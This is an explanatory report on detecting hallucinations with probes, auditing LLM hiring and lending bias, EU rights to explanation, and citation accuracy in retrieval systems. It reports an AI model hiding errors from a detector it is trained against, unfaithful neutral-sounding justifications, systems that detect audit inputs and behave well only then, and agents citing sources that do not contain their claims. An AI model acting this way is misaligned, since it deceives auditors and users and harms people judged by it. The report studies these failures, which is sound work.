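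In another experiment, one model read answers written by another, and the probe ran on the reading model's hidden states. AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when the probe judged its own model's writing. The signal therefore can't come entirely from the writing model's internal uncertainty, which the reading model can't access. The probe may partly reflect how plausible the text is given some of the relevant facts encoded in the reading model. That can make it a good detector, but a high score doesn't explain why the writing model produced the false name.

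### How many flags are right

AUROC does not depend on how common false names are, but the usefulness of a warning does. Suppose an answer contains 1,000 names, of which 5% are false. A detector catches 80% of the false names and wrongly flags 15% of the true ones, rates close to those of Claude's labelling. The share of flags that are right is:

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.15) = 0.04 / 0.1825 ≈ 22%

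The detector flags about 183 names, of which only 40 are false, and misses another 10 that are false. A reader who checks every flag will find nothing wrong almost four times out of five. The flags still save work, because a reader can find 80% of the false names by checking only the flagged 18% of names. About 1.2% of the unflagged names are false.

If half the names were false, 84% of the same detector's flags would be right. So as models get more accurate, a larger share of the flags from a detector with fixed error rates will be false alarms. The best probe for Llama-3.3-70B caught 72% of hallucinated items in long factual answers at a false-alarm rate of 10%. If 5% of names were false, about 27% of its flags would be right.

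Software could act on the flags instead of leaving them to the reader. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA by stopping Llama-3.3-70B whenever the probe's score for a token passed a threshold and replacing the answer with an admission that it didn't know. Without the probe, the model tried about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping it raised the share of attempted answers that were correct, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider this trade-off impractical for real use.

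### Errors that resemble real knowledge

Cheang and colleagues tested whether internal signals detect errors from missing knowledge and errors from false associations equally well. They had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 sentences, such as one about the city where a person was born. For each wrong answer, they blocked self-attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next word changed. They called an error associated if the change was greater than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. LLaMA made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

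They then tested how well five signals separate each kind of error from correct answers. The AUROCs for LLaMA were:

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Hidden state of the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

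All five signals are good at detecting answers that have little to do with the subject. For associated errors, where the wrong answer has a real link to the subject, the two signals that need no internal access are no better than guessing, and the three probes are only somewhat better. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly show whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the result is true. A model that completes a sentence about Obama's birthplace with "Chicago" is drawing on a real association, much as it does when it correctly names where he studied.

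Part of this result follows from the method. The researchers defined associated errors by their dependence on attention to the name, so attention naturally looks similar for these errors and for correct answers. But they also corrupted the hidden states of the name and of the last token, which the definition did not use, and this too affected both groups strongly. The dividing line is still somewhat arbitrary, since two errors on either side of it may hardly differ.

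Associated errors are more common for famous subjects. Cheang and colleagues used Wikipedia page views to sort subjects into three groups by popularity. In the least popular group, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. In the most popular group, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors, so almost three in ten errors were the hard-to-detect kind. Claude's mistake about Karpathy looks similar, because his name was familiar and the paper was closely connected with his field. However, nobody has run this test on this mistake.

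These findings are compatible with the high scores Obeso and colleagues report, because those scores combine all kinds of false items. When Cheang and colleagues mixed the two kinds of error, AUROC was around 0.8. Obeso and colleagues also say their method is less suited to errors that wrongly connect real things, such as Obama and Chicago. But Cheang and colleagues tested only short completions from two small models, and nobody has measured how common associated errors are in the long answers Obeso and colleagues studied.

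The difference also affects how well a model learns to decline questions. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to decline questions on which it had made unassociated errors and keep answering those it had answered correctly. It then declined 82% of new questions with unassociated errors, but only 28% of those with associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, the model declined only 33% of new questions even of that same kind.

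### What hidden states add to the output

A probe's score does not show how much of its information was already available outside the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a reason why probes may be limited in predicting correctness. The model decides whether to refuse, so its hidden states must carry that decision in some form, but whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and the hidden states need not carry that information. In the small models tested, hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over the best prediction from information about the question, a gain small enough to be noise.

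In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) made a similar comparison with models of seven and eight billion parameters. They first built a detector from everything available without hidden states, including the prompt, the answer's wording and probabilities, and how much repeated answers agreed. They then added hidden states and measured the gain in AUROC.

In one task, the models had to recall the official code for a type of cyberattack or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if it included an invented code. Hidden states added about 0.004 to the detection score on this task, compared with about 0.039 on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. But the first task left little room for improvement. For one of the two models, a detector that used only the code the model had written already scored 0.98.

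Carmichael (2026) found in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* that controlling for a model's confidence in its output removed an average of 60.3% of the probe signal across 14 models. The rest could not be recovered from the output, so hidden states do contain information that the output lacks, but less than a probe's raw score suggests.

These results are less damaging to the probes for long answers than they may seem. Obeso and colleagues compared their probes with several output signals, but only one at a time. A combination like the one Li and colleagues built might have narrowed the gap, though nobody has shown that it would. A linear probe also adds almost no computation, while measuring agreement requires generating several answers to each question.

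### From a flag to a correction

Detecting a false statement does not remove it from the text. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at the AI company Goodfire to use probes to correct errors as well as find them. The team worked with Google's Gemma-3-12B and used another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, to label its claims.

One probe finds claims that could be checked, and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe gives a high score, the system prompts Gemma in a separate context to keep, retract or correct the claim, and to write any change. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections. These scores serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes highly rewarded outputs more likely.

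Scoring the first 300 training steps with probes as judges cost about $3,800 in computing, while the researchers estimate that using Gemini would have cost about $344,000.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58% compared with the original model. That figure has three parts:

- **10 percentage points** came from training, because the model made fewer false claims even when nothing was monitoring it.
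- **35 points** came from inserting retractions and corrections into the answer while the model was still writing it. The model then made fewer errors in the rest of the text.
- **13 points** came from resolving the flagged claims themselves.

The trained model on its own accounts for only 10 points of the reduction. The rest requires probes that monitor every answer and a model that stops to revise its claims. The system also had to write 32 possible changes for each flagged claim and use the probes to choose among them to reach 58%. When the researchers kept the changes out of the running text, the reduction fell to 31%. The original model, without the new training, achieved a comparable reduction when it had the same monitoring and inserted its own changes into the text.

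The probes missed 44 of every 100 hallucinations the trained model produced. Of the 56 they caught, the system corrected about 12, retracted about 20 and mishandled about 24. Of the claims the probes flagged, 85% were hallucinations. The test prompts came from a collection that Obeso and colleagues built and tend to draw out many hallucinations, so that percentage would be lower for text with few errors.

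Gemini both supplied the training labels and graded the final answers, so any consistent mistakes could favour the system. The researchers checked its judgments by hand. Answers with inserted changes averaged 59.1 checkable claims, compared with 63.6 for the original model, so a small part of the improvement may come from making fewer claims. In rare cases, repeated changes made the rest of the answer degenerate.

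A model trained against a detector may also learn to hide its errors from the detector instead of making fewer. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on an unchanged copy of the original model, so training could not alter the hidden states the probes read. They saw no sign of evasion but say that longer training might produce it.

Retraction was more common than correction because it requires less information. A model can retract an invented birthday with only some sign that the date is doubtful. Correcting it requires the real date, which the model has to get from another source if its training text didn't include it.

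## Bias: what explanations show about unequal treatment

A biased answer may contain nothing false, so checking its facts may not reveal the bias the way it would reveal an invented birthday. For example, a biased model's rejection of a single job applicant can look reasonable.

Someone who suspects bias has to find out whether the model treats groups differently, what the difference depends on, and whether it is unjustified. Only a comparison across many cases can show that a difference exists. Explanations can help identify what it depends on, such as a name or a college. Whether the difference is unjustified depends on the purpose of the decision, so no description of the model's hidden states can settle it. An employer who needs drivers can turn away people without a driving licence even if one group holds fewer licences, but the same rule would be hard to defend for a desk job.

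### A paired test

Suppose an employer takes 1,000 applications and gives each one to a model twice. One copy has a name common in group A and the other has a name common in group B, and nothing else differs. The model invites 300 of the applicants with group A names and 270 of those with group B names:

gap = 300/1,000 − 270/1,000 = 3 percentage points

ratio = 270/300 = 0.90

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) cites an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. About 6.5% of the applications with typically Black names led to a callback. The rate for typically White names was about 3.2 percentage points higher, which means they got 50% more callbacks. The ratio is useful because a gap of 3 points matters more when few applicants get a callback.

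The employer also has to rule out chance. Pairs in which both copies got the same answer don't help to show which group the model favours, so a standard method, McNemar's test, uses only the others:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of pairs in which the model invited only the applicant with the group A name, and c is the number in which it invited only the applicant with the group B name. If the names make no difference on average, b and c should be about equal, and χ² will be above 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The same 3-point gap can give very different values of χ². With b = 60 and c = 30, χ² is 9.3, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With b = 200 and c = 170, χ² is 2.3, which chance could easily produce.

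An explanation of one applicant's result can't replace this test. In the earlier interview example, the name's Shapley value would be −0.05 whether the other group's names scored −0.05 or 0.

Swapping in a name from the other group is more informative, but one swap can still mislead. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, favoured White names overall. Yet in 443 pairs it chose the Black-named candidate and rejected the otherwise identical White-named one, so anyone who saw only one of those pairs would have misjudged its overall bias.

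### What audits of hiring have found

In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software to large companies, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

Gao and colleagues ran their paired test on 14 models, using 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real American job postings. Each model had to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a candidate a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo said yes to candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than to those with Black names. It chose only the candidate with the White name in 953 pairs and only the candidate with the Black name in 443. A field experiment at 108 large American companies found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction.

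None of the 13 later models clearly favoured White names. Seven favoured Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and these gaps remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of models tested. Two others had smaller gaps that were not significant after this correction, and four had no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women, Claude 3 Haiku by as much as 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex.

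Gao and colleagues suspect that developers first overcorrected when training models to behave acceptably, then later got closer to neutrality. This explanation fits their results, but they did not test it, and only one model represents the older end of the trend. They also switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so their figures may not hold for products that use it.

A model with almost no overall gender gap can still be biased in particular industries. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an earlier test, JobFair, that covered healthcare, finance and construction. Seven of the ten models tested were biased against men in at least one of those industries.

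### Prompts that change the result

Several early studies found that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025) at first got the same result in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave models real CVs with the names changed, along with one of four instructions not to discriminate, and found gaps of less than 2 points in the four models whose weights they could study.

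The researchers then added the employer's name, the location and a description of its culture from a public careers page to make the prompt more like one a company might use. With details about Meta, the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

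The effects of other changes were hard to predict. Asking GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. For this second test, the researchers used an older Claude model because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.

Karvonen and Marks thought Meta's language about diversity might be responsible for the gap, since its careers page welcomes people "from all backgrounds". They deleted those phrases, but the gap stayed about the same size. They could produce and measure the bias at will but could not say what in the text caused it.

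An employer therefore can't rely on a fairness result from someone else's prompt. The test has to use the same instructions, job details and model as the real system, and it has to be repeated when any of these change.

### Proxies

A paired test that swaps only names can miss bias that operates through other details in an application. Suppose the employer removes all names, but the model lowers the chance of an invitation by 10 percentage points for applicants who attended a certain college. If 40% of group B and 5% of group A went there, the penalty lowers group B's invitation rate by 4 points and group A's by 0.5, creating a gap of 3.5 points. The test would not detect this gap because both copies of each application list the same college.

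The college is a proxy, a detail that carries information about group membership. A postcode can also be a proxy where people of different backgrounds live in different areas. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research showing that hiring tools can disadvantage a group even when developers leave protected characteristics out of the data.

The way a person writes can be a proxy for race and other personal characteristics. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported that language models judged people more harshly when their words were in African American English, even though the text never mentioned race. Karvonen and Marks cite other work in which models inferred personal characteristics from writing style, and a company can't remove style from a cover letter without rewriting the letter.

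Karvonen and Marks tested college as a proxy for race. They added one line to anonymous CVs saying that the candidate was active in a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are White. The researchers chose colleges of broadly similar standing from the same two cities. With the Meta details in the prompt, the models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse.

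This shows that a college can change the decision, but not that race is the reason, because a college suggests prestige and academic focus as well as race.

The other way to find a proxy is to compare the results of real applicants from each group. Real groups may also differ in qualifications, so the employer has to decide which qualifications count and compare people who are equally qualified. The gap of 3.5 points disappears from the comparison if the employer treats the college as a qualification, and remains otherwise. To defend the gap, an employer has to show that the college is relevant to the job.

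### Neutral reasons for unequal decisions

The simplest way to check a model's decision for bias would be to look for race or gender among the reasons it writes. Karvonen and Marks tried this on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash in settings where the models had shown clear bias. They searched the justifications for keywords and had GPT-4o review them. Neither method found any justification that mentioned race or gender.

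They then tested Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to write longer reasoning, in a setting where it accepted Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. They looked only at the 63 CVs for which changing the candidate's apparent race or sex changed its decision. Again, they found no acknowledgement of this effect in the model's reasoning.

Both versions of each CV listed the same qualifications, so reasons based only on qualifications can't explain why one version passed and the other failed. Those reasons may still be partly true, since a borderline candidate has real strengths and weaknesses for the model to write about. Miles Turpin's team had found a similar omission in its 2023 test of social stereotypes.

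A human reviewer may not notice the bias either. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* describes an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs using simulated AI systems whose recommendations favored certain races. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time.

These omissions can occur without any intent to deceive, but a company could also design a system to mislead its auditors. LIME and some ways of computing Shapley values run a model on many altered inputs, which often don't resemble real applications. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a discriminatory system can detect these artificial inputs and apply a harmless rule to them, while it continues to discriminate against real people. The explanation then describes the harmless rule. A paired test with realistic applications is harder to fool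 in this way, because the system cannot easily distinguish the test from ordinary use.

### Removing features linked to bias

If the cause of a gap is in the hidden states, a researcher with access to the weights could try to remove it there. Samuel Marks and colleagues took an early approach in their 2024 work on sparse feature circuits, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find the features that affect an output and then editing them.

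Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, adapted this method to ask whether a model can lose a stereotype but keep related knowledge. They had Google's Gemma-2-9B attach a race or sex to 41 professions, for which there is no right answer, and to a list of names, for which their data supplied one. For professions, they measured bias as the distance between the model's answers and an even split:

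KL = Σ P(c) log [P(c) / R(c)]

P(c) is the share of answers in category c, and R(c) is the share in an even split. If the model labels nurses female 80% of the time and male 20%, the KL divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19, compared with 0 for an even split.

They then set the 100 highest-ranked features in each layer to zero. Removing the features that most affected the model's answers about race and names cut racial bias for professions by 34.2% and reduced accuracy on names by 2.1%. Doing the same for sex cut bias by only 6.1% but slightly improved accuracy.

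Other reasonable ways of choosing features failed. One kept only the features that both affected the answers and tended to be active when a group was mentioned, but this could raise racial bias by more than 95%. The successful edit moved the answers for engineers and developers closer to an even split, but moved those for janitors and carpenters further from it.

The same approach did worse on education. When the researchers removed the features that most affected the model's answers about which degree a job requires, bias rose by 75.5%, measured against American employment data. The model had started to answer "Bachelor's" for almost every job. When they instead removed features that merely correlated with education levels, this bias fell by about 31%.

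Most of the features behind the 34.2% reduction responded to formal phrasing, technical terms and academic language rather than to any mention of race. A search for features labelled "Black" or "female" would have missed them. Shan and Mueller think the model had learned to associate formal language with certain groups, though the labels alone can't prove this.

Their measure scores the labels a model gives to professions in a word game, so it may not predict how the model would treat job applicants. A model that labels most engineers "Asian" might still treat all applicants for an engineering job equally.

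### Editing one direction

Karvonen and Marks measured hiring decisions, and they did not use an SAE. They recorded hidden states for texts about people of different races, averaged them for each group, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction for race. They found a direction for gender in the same way. While the model read an application, they moved every hidden state to a neutral point along each direction:

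v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here v is the original hidden state, u is the direction scaled to length 1, and v · u measures how far v lies along u. The midpoint between the two groups' averages along u is b. Suppose v is (2, 1), u is (0.6, 0.8) and the group averages are 1.5 and −0.5, so b is 0.5. Then v · u is 2, which is 1.5 above the midpoint. Subtracting 1.5 × u from v gives (1.1, −0.2), which lies at the midpoint. Every applicant ends up with the same value along u, and the components at right angles to u don't change.

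With the edit, gaps were usually under 1 point and always under 2.5, even in the prompts that had produced gaps of up to 11. The directions came from short artificial texts but still worked on real CVs with company details. An earlier attempt that Karvonen and Marks cite did less well. It cut racial bias by about half in two smaller models and worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed.

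The edit also shrank the college gap. The researchers had found the race direction without using college information, so this is good evidence that the models had inferred race from the alumni line. It isn't conclusive, because a direction that separates typically Black from typically White names could also carry information about social class.

To measure the cost, Karvonen and Marks ran the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

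| Model | Score before the edit | Score after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

The loss is trivial for two models, but the smallest got almost 4 more questions wrong in every 100. A cruder edit that set the value along each direction to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give usable answers. The main edit changed acceptance rates for candidates by at most 1.8 percentage points in settings where the models had not been biased.

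An employer who uses GPT-4o or Claude through a website can't make this edit, because it requires access to the model's weights. The edit shows that the gap depended on information along these directions. Knowing that is enough to reduce the gap, but it doesn't explain why details about Meta produced it.

### Equal decisions from unequal hidden states

A model can also pass a paired test while its hidden states still differ by race. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary draft, Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27% of applications with typically White names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names. Only 22 pairs got different decisions, 12 in one direction and 10 in the other.

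Inside the model, the average difference between the two versions grew from layer to layer and almost vanished at the last one. To test whether this difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann multiplied it by as much as 40 and added it to the hidden states of 32 White-named applicants whom the model had approved. In some of the middle layers, this turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. Applying the difference in the opposite direction to approved Black-named applicants had little effect. In another model, Qwen2.5-14B, decisions changed most for the Black-named applicants instead.

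The experiment shows that the model holds information about race that could change a decision, but not that this information did change any. The paired test suggests that it hardly mattered. The added difference is normally about 1% of the size of a hidden state, so multiplying it by 40 creates a state that no name would produce. As a control, the researchers used differences between names of the same race, which had much less effect. But those differences were smaller before they were multiplied, so multiplying them by the same number made a smaller change to the hidden state, which may explain some of the contrast.

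Unused information matters in practice. Tripathy and Buckmann had another model search for instructions that would make Gemma treat the two groups differently. None of the instructions it found mentioned race, yet with one of them Gemma approved about 38% of White-named applicants and 10% of Black-named ones. This was a deliberate attack, but Karvonen and Marks got gaps of 11 percentage points just by adding details that a company might include in good faith.

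Shifting Gemma-3's hidden states towards the average for Black applicants led it to refuse mortgages, while in the hiring tests, models from the same family favoured Black candidates. Both results can be right because the tasks differ, but an auditor who had seen only the mortgage experiment would probably have predicted bias against Black candidates in hiring.

Tripathy and Buckmann used SAEs to look for features that were more active for one group and found none related to race. They suggest that the information may be spread over many features, or that their SAEs had too few. Failing to find such features is therefore not evidence that a model ignores race.

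### The right to an explanation in the EU

In the European Union, people have some legal right to know why an automated decision went against them. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitled the customer to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it.

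According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, the administrative court in Vienna held that the customer should receive at least the data used and the mathematical formula behind the score. The Vienna court had also asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law requires, and the press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the answer. The firm must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

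If a firm objects that this would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot rule out access in every case that involves a trade secret.

The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. A model's neutral-sounding reasons would not meet that requirement if the decision was based on something else. If the firm uses a formula with a few inputs, it can comply by showing how each one affected the score. With a language model, it could at least rerun the application with changed details and report the results.

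The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk page *Article 86*, a person can ask the organisation that made a decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include employment and access to essential services. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if a human made the final decision, as long as it was based on the system's output.

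It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended timetable, gives 2 August 2026 as the general start date, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. But a July 2026 amendment postponed the rules on high-risk systems. The rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk now apply only from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. A company could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain.

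Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, its practical effect will probably be limited because the GDPR already provides much of the same protection. The consumer organisation BEUC says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

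An explanation may not be enough to show discrimination. To find out whether a system treats women worse than men, a rejected applicant would need other applicants' results, which Article 86 does not mention.

The organisation that runs the system has those results, but to measure a racial gap among real applicants it needs to know their race, which the GDPR treats as sensitive data. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias where strictly necessary. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, extends this permission, under the same safeguards, to organisations that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the new rule allows such checks for systems that are not high-risk but does not require them.

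## Source citation: how it works and what a reader can check

A source citation gives readers evidence for a statement but does not make the model less of a black box. For checking facts, that evidence can be more useful than an explanation of how the model works. The model's internal signals often fail to reveal errors such as the claim that Obama was born in Chicago, but a reader can check a reliable biography and find that he was born in Honolulu.

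### From a question to a cited answer

Chatbots that cite sources usually rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which joins a retriever, a program that finds documents, to a language model that writes from them. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Software divides a collection of documents into passages of, say, 100 words.
2. The retriever scores the passages against the question and picks the best few. It may count shared words, giving rare words more weight, or turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers and compare those.
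3. Software numbers the chosen passages and puts them in the prompt, together with the question and instructions for citing.
4. The model writes an answer that includes passage numbers, and software turns the numbers into links.

Instructions on when to cite a source vary. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, told a small Llama model to cite a document if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. *CITECHOICE* (2026), an experiment that imitates commercial AI search, restricts the model to the supplied sources and requires a citation for every factual sentence. Such a strict rule could lead a model to cite sources that barely support its sentences.

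The model produces a citation marker the same way it produces any other token. Software can easily check that the marker's number belongs to one of the supplied passages, but none of the four steps checks whether that passage supports the sentence.

The answer also depends on what the retriever finds. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) searched 21 million Wikipedia passages, and the five best matches for each question contained only 56.8% of the expected answers. Newer systems called deep research agents run many searches before writing a long report that may link to more than 100 pages.

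### Citation recall and precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues also built ALCE, a benchmark that scores cited answers automatically. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited passages fully support:

citation recall = supported sentences / all sentences

A sentence with several citations counts as supported if the passages support it when taken together. A sentence without a citation counts as unsupported.

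Citation precision is the share of citations that are useful:

citation precision = useful citations / all citations

A citation is useless if the passages cited for a sentence don't together support the sentence. Even when they do, a citation is useless if its passage doesn't support the sentence alone and the other passages together do. Let φ(P, s) be 1 if the passages P support sentence s and 0 if they don't, and let C be all the passages that s cites. If φ(C, s) = 1, the citation to passage c is useless when φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1.

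An invented answer about an invented bridge shows how the scores work:

| Sentence | Cited passages | Supported? | Useful citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931. | Passage 1 gives the date. | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| It is 420 metres long. | Passage 2 gives the length. Passage 3 describes an old ferry. | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Ada Brandt designed it. | Passage 4 names her as the designer. | Yes | 1 of 1 |
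| It carries 20,000 vehicles a day. | Passage 5 gives that figure for another bridge. | No | 0 of 1 |

Three of the four sentences are supported, so recall is 3/4. Three of the five citations are useful, so precision is 3/5. If the second sentence had also mentioned the ferry, it would have needed both passages, so both citations would have counted as useful.

A second language model checks whether a passage supports a sentence. Its verdicts matched human judgments 85.1% of the time for citation recall and 77.6% for citation precision. Agreement was lower for precision partly because the model can't detect partial support, which the human judges credited.

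The scores are less reliable when a system selects answers to maximise them. When ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question and software kept the one with the best citation recall, the recall measured by ALCE rose by 8.6 percentage points, but the recall measured by human judges rose by only 4.6 points.

Neither score measures whether an answer is true or complete. A system that copies the best-matching passage and cites it gets almost perfect citation scores, even if the passage answers only half the question. ALCE therefore scores the content of answers separately. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) adapts the two citation scores to collections that contain more than text.

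### Citing while writing or afterwards

Software can also add citations after the model finishes writing. Gao and colleagues compared the two approaches using a March 2023 version of ChatGPT. In one, the model received five passages and cited them as it wrote. In the other, it answered from memory, and software then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence.

| Questions and method | Expected content in the answer | Citation recall |
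|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, citing while writing | 40.4% | 73.6% |
| Factual questions, citations added afterwards | 38.3% | 26.7% |
| "How" and "why" questions, citing while writing | 12.0% | 51.1% |
| "How" and "why" questions, citations added afterwards | 18.6% | 15.5% |

Citing while writing produced much better citations but not always better answers. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that irrelevant passages could distract the model. They also found that answers written from memory were often correct but worded so differently from the retrieved passages that a match was hard to find.

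This comparison changes two things at once, because the model whose answers were cited afterwards also wrote them without the documents. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) separates the two. Llama-3.1-70B wrote answers from documents and cited them as it wrote, with a recall of 61.4% and a precision of 58.1%. A much smaller model, trained for the task, then added new citations to the same answers. Its recall was lower (54.8%) but its precision was higher (65.9%), and a combined score was almost identical. Late citations can therefore be about as accurate as early ones, provided the model wrote the answer from documents.

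A citation that software adds after the model has written a sentence can't have influenced that sentence. Even a citation that the model writes along with its answer may be a post-rationalization, a fitting source attached to an answer the model already had.

### What a reader may find behind a link

A reader who follows a citation can find four different situations:

- **An invented reference.** The page or paper never existed.
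- **A real source that does not support the claim.** Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of an answer that Berlin is the capital of Germany, with a citation to a document about Berlin's nightlife. The answer is true, but the document doesn't show it.
- **A source that supports the claim but is unreliable or wrong.** According to BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the search assistant Perplexity stated as fact that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla can provoke hostility. It had drawn on a satirical column.
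- **A reliable source that supports the claim.** This is what a reader hopes for.

Researchers use the term citation correctness to mean only that the source supports the statement. A link to a satirical column or to a page that gives the wrong birthday can therefore be a correct citation.

Some errors in cited answers take more work to find than others. Software can catch many invented links by trying to open them. Somebody has to read a source to find out whether it supports the claim, which can take minutes for a web page and much longer for a medical paper. A reader who checks only the cited source can't detect an error in the source itself.

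### Audits of deployed systems

Recent audits suggest that unsupported claims are now a bigger problem than invented sources. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested AI agents on unsolved questions in biomedicine. Almost all the papers they cited existed, except those cited by GLM-5.1. Of 4,649 citations to real papers, 37.4% supported the claim and 46.7% partly supported it. The other 15.9% led to the wrong paper, although that figure was 10.6% with a second judging model. The researchers found no sign that answers with wrong-paper citations were otherwise less well grounded, so readers cannot judge an answer's citations by how sound the rest of it seems.

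Unsupported citations can arise when several agents work together. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced errors through AI-Q, a deep research system in which one agent searches, another takes notes and another assembles the report. In one case, the note-taking agent invented a procedure, with commands, for scheduling computing capacity on a Google service and cited Google's real documentation, which doesn't contain those commands. In another, a search tool fabricated a claim and the later agents passed it on, with links to real articles that didn't contain it.

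In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked only whether links worked. When a link failed, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, they counted the page as real but no longer online. Otherwise they counted the link as invented, though it could have pointed to a real page that the archive never saved.

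Across ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, 5% to 18% of links failed and 3% to 13% looked invented. A higher number of links did not indicate better links. Google's deep research agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worst, giving 113 links per question, of which 13.3% looked invented. OpenAI's agent gave 41 links per question, of which 3.5% looked invented.

The failure rate also varied by subject. In a larger test of three models on questions from 32 fields, 4.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

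Broken links are fairly easy to repair. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests links, and let them revise their answers. The share of links confirmed as broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing links the program had already rejected. The program can't detect a working link to the wrong page, and it could not classify 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visits.

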